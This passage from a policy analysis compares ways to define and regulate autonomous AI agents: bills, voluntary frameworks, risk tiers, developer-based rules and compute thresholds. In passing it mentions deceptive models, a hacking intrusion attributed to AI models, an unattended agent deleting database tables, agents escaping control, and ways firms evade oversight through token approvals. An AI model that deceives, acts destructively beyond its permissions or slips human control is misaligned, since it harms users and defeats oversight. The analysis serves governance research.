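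Basing the ban on ability also makes it very broad. Any good language model can deceive a person, since it can write a convincing lie in a story or bluff in a game. To target deception in practice, a drafter would base the ban on a model's propensity to deceive its users. Propensity is harder to measure, but this criterion would not ban an honest model just because it can write convincingly.

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors state in their press release that today's models can "hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. Lawyers could argue about whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. But Schlangen notes that the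 word "automate" has no such qualifier.

This objection is right about the bill's text. The hacking characteristic alone would cover the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Whether the objection counts against the bill depends on what the sponsors want. Sanders has compared AI development to a car heading for a cliff, and a ban that stopped the leading models would fit that view. Such a ban would fit less well with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, or with his hopes for medical breakthroughs. The general-purpose models that might help with medicine are often the same ones that can find flaws in software.

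The penalties make the ban's breadth more serious. Cappelletti reports sentences of up to 20 years in some cases, and Reason objects that the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Because the ban covers possession, someone who downloaded an open-weight model might have to worry about what it can do. Few people could determine that themselves, since even METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold for automated research.

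Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' worries, praised them for taking the subject seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar responds to those who prefer voluntary commitments that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

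The bill was always unlikely to pass a Congress with a Republican majority, and it lapses in January with the others. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. S. 5493 would be a poor source of definitions for that bill, because it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

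A skinny bill would have to address autonomy more directly than S. 5493 does. AI already helps engineers write and test the code for new models, so a ban on all such help would stop ordinary work at every AI company. To ban only research that AI runs by itself, Congress would have to specify how much people must still decide, and finally define the word "meaningful".

### Guidance written for agents

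Governments have so far found it easier to address agents directly in guidance than in binding rules. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to an agent that a firm builds and uses only on its own accounts. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published in September 2025, is guidance with a wider reach. It adds preventing loss of control to its principles and suggests grading risk by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Level of intelligence is closer to capability than to autonomy, so a weak system with too much freedom could get a low grade on that factor.

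Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, went further in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is for organisations that use systems able to plan over several steps to achieve an objective. Its coverage therefore depends on autonomy and goals, not on compute, company size or field of use. The framework is voluntary, but existing law still holds organisations responsible for what their agents do.

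The framework's coverage is broad, but it recommends matching controls to each deployment. An organisation should consider what data and outside systems an agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions can be undone, and how far it follows a fixed procedure or uses its own judgement. The organisation should then limit the agent's tools and permissions to what the task needs, and require human approval at important points, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. It should also check that automation bias isn't undermining these approvals.

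The billing firm could apply this advice in an afternoon by removing the overnight agent's ability to delete tables, or by making it wait until morning for permission to delete them. The rest of the agent's job would stay the same. Singapore's loose definition works because a firm that isn't sure whether its software counts as an agent loses little by following the advice anyway. If the same definition carried a fine of $1 million a day, firms would want to know exactly how many steps of planning make a system an agent.

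## Combined rules and how they sort the same systems

A thermostat acts without a person and a chess program pursues a goal, so a rule enforced with fines needs criteria beyond autonomy and goal-directedness. Several proposals add other properties, such as how capable a system is or how many kinds of work it can do. The main alternatives regulate the company that builds a system, regardless of how the system behaves.

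### Tiers that count strong properties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most detailed combined rule. Anthony Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in autonomy, generality and intelligence, whose initials spell AGI. He considers a system that lacks any one of these easier to manage. For example, a self-driving car acts alone but can only drive, and a question-answering system may be highly intelligent but only responds when asked.

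The proposed risk tiers (RT) depend mainly on how many of the three properties are strong.

| Tier | Systems in it | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
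| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on that risk, plus requirements such as controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over $10^{27}$ operations in training, or $10^{20}$ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Autonomy counts as strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system handles a wide range of tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

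Counting properties gives some odd results. In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, is strong in generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2. MuZero's developer would have to register before training it and arrange audits before releasing it, while GPT-4's developer might need only a safety case. Yet few people would consider MuZero more dangerous than GPT-4. The count gives each property equal weight and leaves out what a system can affect. A note in the proposal partly addresses this by suggesting a higher tier for especially risky narrow systems, such as an expert virology model.

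The tiers would need a regulator and probably years of legislation, so Aguirre wants liability to come first. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would pay for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care. The law already treats carriers of explosives and gasoline in a similar way. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, had used little compute, or was safe and controllable. The developer would write the safety case, and an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve it. Cohen and colleagues proposed a ban on capable long-term planners, whereas liability alone would let a company build a dangerous system if it was willing to pay for the consequences. Aguirre's proposal therefore also lets judges order a halt.

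### Profiles instead of tiers

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) keep the properties separate and give each system a profile of four scores. Their autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels of driving automation. The "principal" is whoever the system acts for.

| Level | What the system can do alone |
|---|---|
| A.0 None | Nothing beyond what the principal dictates |
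| A.1 Restricted | One automated task, while the principal directly oversees the rest |
| A.2 Partial | A range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over |
| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks in certain circumstances, with the principal overseeing the exceptions |
| A.5 Full | All tasks, with no oversight or control |

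The efficacy score combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system gets E.3 if it has limited power over physical objects, or moderate power in a setting where people have to carry out its suggestions. Goal complexity runs from having no goal (GC.0) to generating new goals without limit (GC.5), and generality runs from no ability in any domain (G.0) to the ability to do every human cognitive task (G.5).

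A Waymo self-driving car scores A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. It drives without a human but may ask for help in unusual situations. Its actions on the road are mostly irreversible, and it has to balance safety, speed and comfort. It can only drive.

The other profiles show why a rule should consider more than autonomy. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3, so a rule based on autonomy alone would treat a Go program like an agent that operates a computer. They differ in efficacy, with AlphaGo at E.1 and Claude at E.3. But the four scores don't establish legal duties on their own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review at A.1 and continuous monitoring with an override at A.4, and they warn that complex goals make a system harder to check. They don't say what a regulator should do with a system that scores high on one dimension and low on another.

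Watson answers that question with a formula in *Beyond Compute*. A regulator would score a system from 0 to 10 on 13 factors, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Autonomy and agency have a weight of 11%, and training compute 7%. If the billing firm switched off its agent's approval step and the autonomy score rose from 2 to 8, the total would rise by only $6 \times 0.11 = 0.66$ points out of 10, which might not move the agent across any threshold. A weighted sum also lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another. That makes sense if the factors are substitutes, but a harmless training method doesn't make an unsupervised agent with a database password any safer.

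The autonomy scale is flawed in a different way, because it describes what a system "can" do alone. Lassiter and Bent point out that most ratings of autonomy, including this one, rely on capability benchmarks, although designers can set autonomy separately. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) fix this with two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*. All six work for ExxonMobil companies and wrote the framework for the business's own agents. A reviewer first grades what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and this grade limits how much autonomy anyone may grant it. The reviewer then picks a permitted level, from A1 to A5, at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the team has to redesign the application.

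The billing agent would probably be a C4, the grade for advanced coding agents. At permitted level A3, a person must approve each action unless the agent can undo it or has some other safeguard. The agent could therefore save code changes to a repository overnight, because someone can reverse them in the morning, but it would need approval before erasing customer records. Running the whole job unattended, including irreversible steps, would require A4 and a much stronger justification. This approach is more practical than a profile for a company deciding how to use an agent, but it relies on the company to judge its own risk. A law would have to involve someone else in that judgment.

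### Tracking a system as it changes

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that any one-off grading will become outdated. They would continuously track the "3As": decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without intervention) and accountability (who answers for the result). Authority and autonomy can change independently. A bank's fraud detector might run all night unsupervised but only flag suspicious payments for staff. If the bank then lets it decline payments, its authority rises sharply but its process autonomy stays the same.

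The main example is an AI system that helps a city dispatch ambulances and fire engines. At first, human dispatchers make the decisions. The system does more in real time as the city comes to rely on it, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers. Nobody has reclassified the system, but oversight designed for the early version no longer fits.

Engin and Hand say oversight should change when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, when inspecting the process is no longer enough and someone has to check results, when advice turns into decisions, or when separate systems begin to behave as a group. A hospital could watch for the shift from advice to decisions by recording how often doctors override a diagnostic tool. If they almost never do, the tool is making the decisions in practice. Overrides may also be rare because the tool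 has improved, so the hospital would need to check separately whether the advice was right.

The 3As are more useful for setting duties than for deciding which systems a law covers, because someone must already be required to track a system before tracking can reveal anything. Engin and Hand accept that categories are still necessary. They would keep, for example, the EU AI Act's risk tiers for the basic duties and use tracking to adjust oversight within each tier. They also acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to measure a system on each dimension, and they warn that changing thresholds too often would leave companies unsure of their obligations.

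### Regulating the developer instead

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would largely stop sorting systems and regulate companies instead. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing AI for a wide range of intellectual tasks in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's risky activities as a whole.

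They reach this position partly because compute thresholds have faults. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below $10^{26}$ operations, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to produce artificial training data, and different states might decide differently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution for now about triggers that refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Researchers disagree about what these properties are and how to measure them, and the properties may first appear during training, when measurement is hardest. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to test for deception, since a company that never tested would never find that the law applied to it. The same objections apply to goal-directedness, and a time-horizon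 threshold would also discourage testing.

They take banking regulation as their example. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. AI companies resemble banks in this respect. A spy might steal a secret training method, or a company might own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent and another, much weaker, that knows how to make a biological weapon. An inspector who examines one model at a time would miss both dangers. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this argument, because a rule for developers would have applied to OpenAI's unreleased models from the start.

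Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, makes a broader case for regulating inputs, such as developers, compute and data, and accepting less control over outcomes. Ordinary product law assumes that a user misused a tool or that the tool was faulty. That assumption fails for an autonomous agent because nobody chose what it did, particularly if it serves many users at once or works from vague instructions. Leicht acknowledges that the drawbacks of this approach include some scams, lost jobs and easier crimes that stricter product rules might have prevented.

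Here autonomy is a reason to stop regulating systems by what they do, which is the opposite of what Chan and colleagues concluded. The argument is strongest for agents that have escaped anyone's control. It is weaker for the billing agent, because an identifiable employee switched off the approval step and the firm could switch it back on.

Others defend compute thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI agreed in 2025 that these thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable to developer-level thresholds for the time being, provided officials could update them quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a compute rule burdens hardly anyone. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that two models with identical capabilities may face different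 rules under frontier-model definitions.

California's SB 53 combines the approaches by imposing its heavier duties on developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The same changes removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says a state department must instead review the definitions every year and recommend updates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had warned that any useful threshold would be a compromise between what matters and what people can measure.

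### Five rules and six systems

Applying the rules to the same systems shows how much the choice of rule affects which systems are covered. The compute rule covers any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the time-horizon rule covers any model with a horizon of at least eight hours at 50% success. The human-involvement rule covers any system that acts without meaningful human involvement. The developer-size rule uses the $1 billion test, and the remaining rule is Aguirre's set of tiers.

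The six systems need some assumptions:

- The protein-structure predictor is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.
- The chatbot and both versions of the coding agent use one frontier model. It took between $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ operations to train, has a 20-hour horizon and matches experts at a broad range of tasks. Its developer spends several billion dollars a year on AI.
- In the version with approvals, a competent employee reads every command before allowing it.
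- The trading algorithm belongs to a mid-sized trading firm and places orders faster than anyone can read them.
- The team consists of three small open-weight models that a hobbyist has connected in a loop and left running overnight. Each took under $10^{25}$ operations to train and has a one-hour horizon.

Entries marked with an asterisk are judgements made for this comparison. The others follow from the assumptions, the rule's wording or its author's examples.

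| System | Compute | Aguirre's tier | Time horizon | Human involvement | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Not covered | RT-1 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered* |
| Frontier chatbot without tools | Covered | RT-3* | Covered* | Not covered* | Covered |
| Coding agent with approvals | Covered | RT-3 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Same agent, unattended | Covered | RT-3 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
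| Trading algorithm | Not covered | RT-2* | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Team of small open models | Not covered | RT-2* | Not covered* | Covered | Not covered* |

The unattended coding agent is the only system that every rule covers. The compute and time-horizon columns match for every system, which isn't surprising, since compute is a proxy for capability and time horizon is a measure of it. They would differ for a model that reached a long time horizon with little compute.

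Switching off the approvals changes only the human-involvement column. The tier stays the same because strong autonomy includes systems that someone can "easily" make autonomous, and switching off the approvals only requires ticking a box. Four of the five rules therefore give the same result before and after the change that matters most to the billing firm's customers. The other rule depends on the employee reviewing well, and studies of automation bias suggest that even careful reviewers miss a lot.

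For the chatbot, the main disagreement is about which harm the rule should prevent. A person reads its answers and decides what to do, so the human-involvement rule excludes the chatbot. A regulator worried about loss of control might accept that, but one worried about weapons would not. The human-involvement entry is a judgement because a drafter could decide that persuasive messages count as actions. The horizon entry depends on whether the rule applies to the model, which would pass METR's tests once it had tools, or to the product on sale, which could not attempt most of them. The tier depends on how easily a customer could build a loop around the chatbot, which would probably take no more than an afternoon with a model this capable.

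AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, according to Aguirre, and it takes no actions. It is in RT-1 because it matches experts at its one task. The developer-size rule covers it only because Google DeepMind built it, and would exempt a university that trained the same program. Even for Google, the entry is a judgement, since Ball and Ramakrishnan set narrow systems aside and a legislature might exclude them. AlphaFold itself is a poor candidate for any of these rules. But a small model that designed viruses would get the same entries, apart from any special tier for virology, so a rule meant to cover dangerous biology would have to mention it explicitly.

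The trading algorithm shows that the human-involvement rule covers too much. Its orders go out before anyone can review them, but it can only trade, and financial regulators already supervise trading firms. The algorithm's tier depends on whether outperforming human traders counts as expert-level intelligence. If it does, every firm with a good algorithm would have to register it before training. A drafter could avoid this by requiring both a long horizon and a lack of human involvement. Of the six systems, that rule would cover only the unattended coding agent.

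That combination would also leave out the team of small models, unless someone tested the three together. As one system, they might complete tasks that none could manage alone, and they would move up to RT-3 if they matched experts across many fields. The compute rule counts each model separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a group of small models running in parallel to criticise compute thresholds, but their own rule covers such a group only if a large developer runs it or, perhaps, built the models in it. They concede that developer-based rules may miss dangerous systems behind the frontier and write that they "do not have any very good answer".

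### Token approvals

Companies would respond to any of these rules by changing the features of their systems that the rule measures. The cheapest response to a rule about human involvement is to add an "approve" button and hire someone to press it. This can show up in the logs. An employee who approved 200 commands in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each, too little time to read most of them. In subtler cases, it would help to check how often employees override the system and whether they catch errors planted as a test.

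Shifting the burden of proof to operators would also help. The law could presume that nobody meaningfully reviews an agent's actions unless the operator produces evidence of real review. Operators can document review more easily than inspectors can because they have the logs. However, small firms with honest reviewers would have to keep records they don't keep now.

A presumption could also deal with developers who avoid measuring a dangerous property. Any model above a modest level of compute could count as having a long time horizon until a test showed otherwise. The developer would then want the test done, but it would also want a low score, so the tester would need to be independent and skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities.

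### Splitting a system or a company

A developer could stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts already look past such arrangements in company, labour and banking law, and so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates together with its own. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors.

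Splitting the technology is harder to detect. Suppose a company trains a large model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, then uses its outputs to train two specialist models with $10^{25}$ operations each. The two specialists work together in a loop. Each of the three models is under the $10^{26}$ threshold. Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the final output, including the large model's training, so the total would be $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, which is over the threshold.

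This method stops counting wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. Without a limit like this, the count would go on indefinitely, but people could reset the total by lightly editing the training data, which would be a new kind of token human involvement. The hobbyist with three downloaded models may also be unable to find out what went into them.

For rules about behaviour, the equivalent answer is to test the connected system as a whole, up to the point of meaningful human involvement.

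### Adding the loop after sale

A company could sell a model with no tools, claim the lighter duties for a passive system, and leave customers to build the agent loop. Watson notes that scaffolding can add agency without retraining or extra compute, so the developer's records would not include the change.

Under Aguirre's liability proposal, a developer can call its system passive only if it proves that the system would have very little ability to act alone "even under modest modification". A protein predictor would easily meet this standard, but a frontier language model probably would not. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A company that runs the model on its own servers could at least watch for automated use and block it, but one that publishes the weights could not.

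For general models, then, the presumption works much like a capability criterion. It also gives developers little reason to sell a version without tools, since that version would carry the same duties. Some duties therefore have to fall on whoever adds the autonomy. Article 25 of the EU AI Act is a precedent. Under it, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that a blurred line between model and system leads to misplaced and duplicated duties, but finds some blurring acceptable if each duty has an identifiable party to carry it out.

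The billing firm could reasonably be responsible for the agent's permissions, logs and approval step. It couldn't be responsible for finding a hidden tendency in the model's weights, so the developer would still have to test for that and tell customers what it found. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about duties on users in general. Under a Texas bill of 2025, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. Limiting an agent rule to a short list of serious actions would keep it from reaching that far. None of this would do much about the hobbyist, whose duty no inspector was likely to enforce before something went wrong.

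### Reassessment when permissions change

An assessment can become inaccurate as soon as someone gives the agent a new password. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. They also ask how much an agent must change before it counts as a different agent. Under autonomy certificates like those Feng and colleagues proposed, this question would come up every time a firm changed a tool.

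A rule can avoid that question by naming the changes that count, and the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would help. At level A2, an agent needs approval, from a person or an equivalent outside check, before any action with real consequences. At A3 it can act alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also pass some of its authority to other agents. A law could require a new assessment whenever an operator moved an agent from A2 to A3 or from A3 to A4. The assessment would then be required when an employee ticks "don't ask again" (a move to A3) or an agent starts to build a team (a move to A4), but not for a new spell-checker.

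The reassessment need not take much work. If the firm has kept capability and permission separate, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, it only has to consider what the new permission lets the agent do, without testing the model again. This is safe only while the model stays the same. If the developer updates the model, the firm needs to know, even if the permissions haven't changed, so that it can decide whether they are still appropriate.
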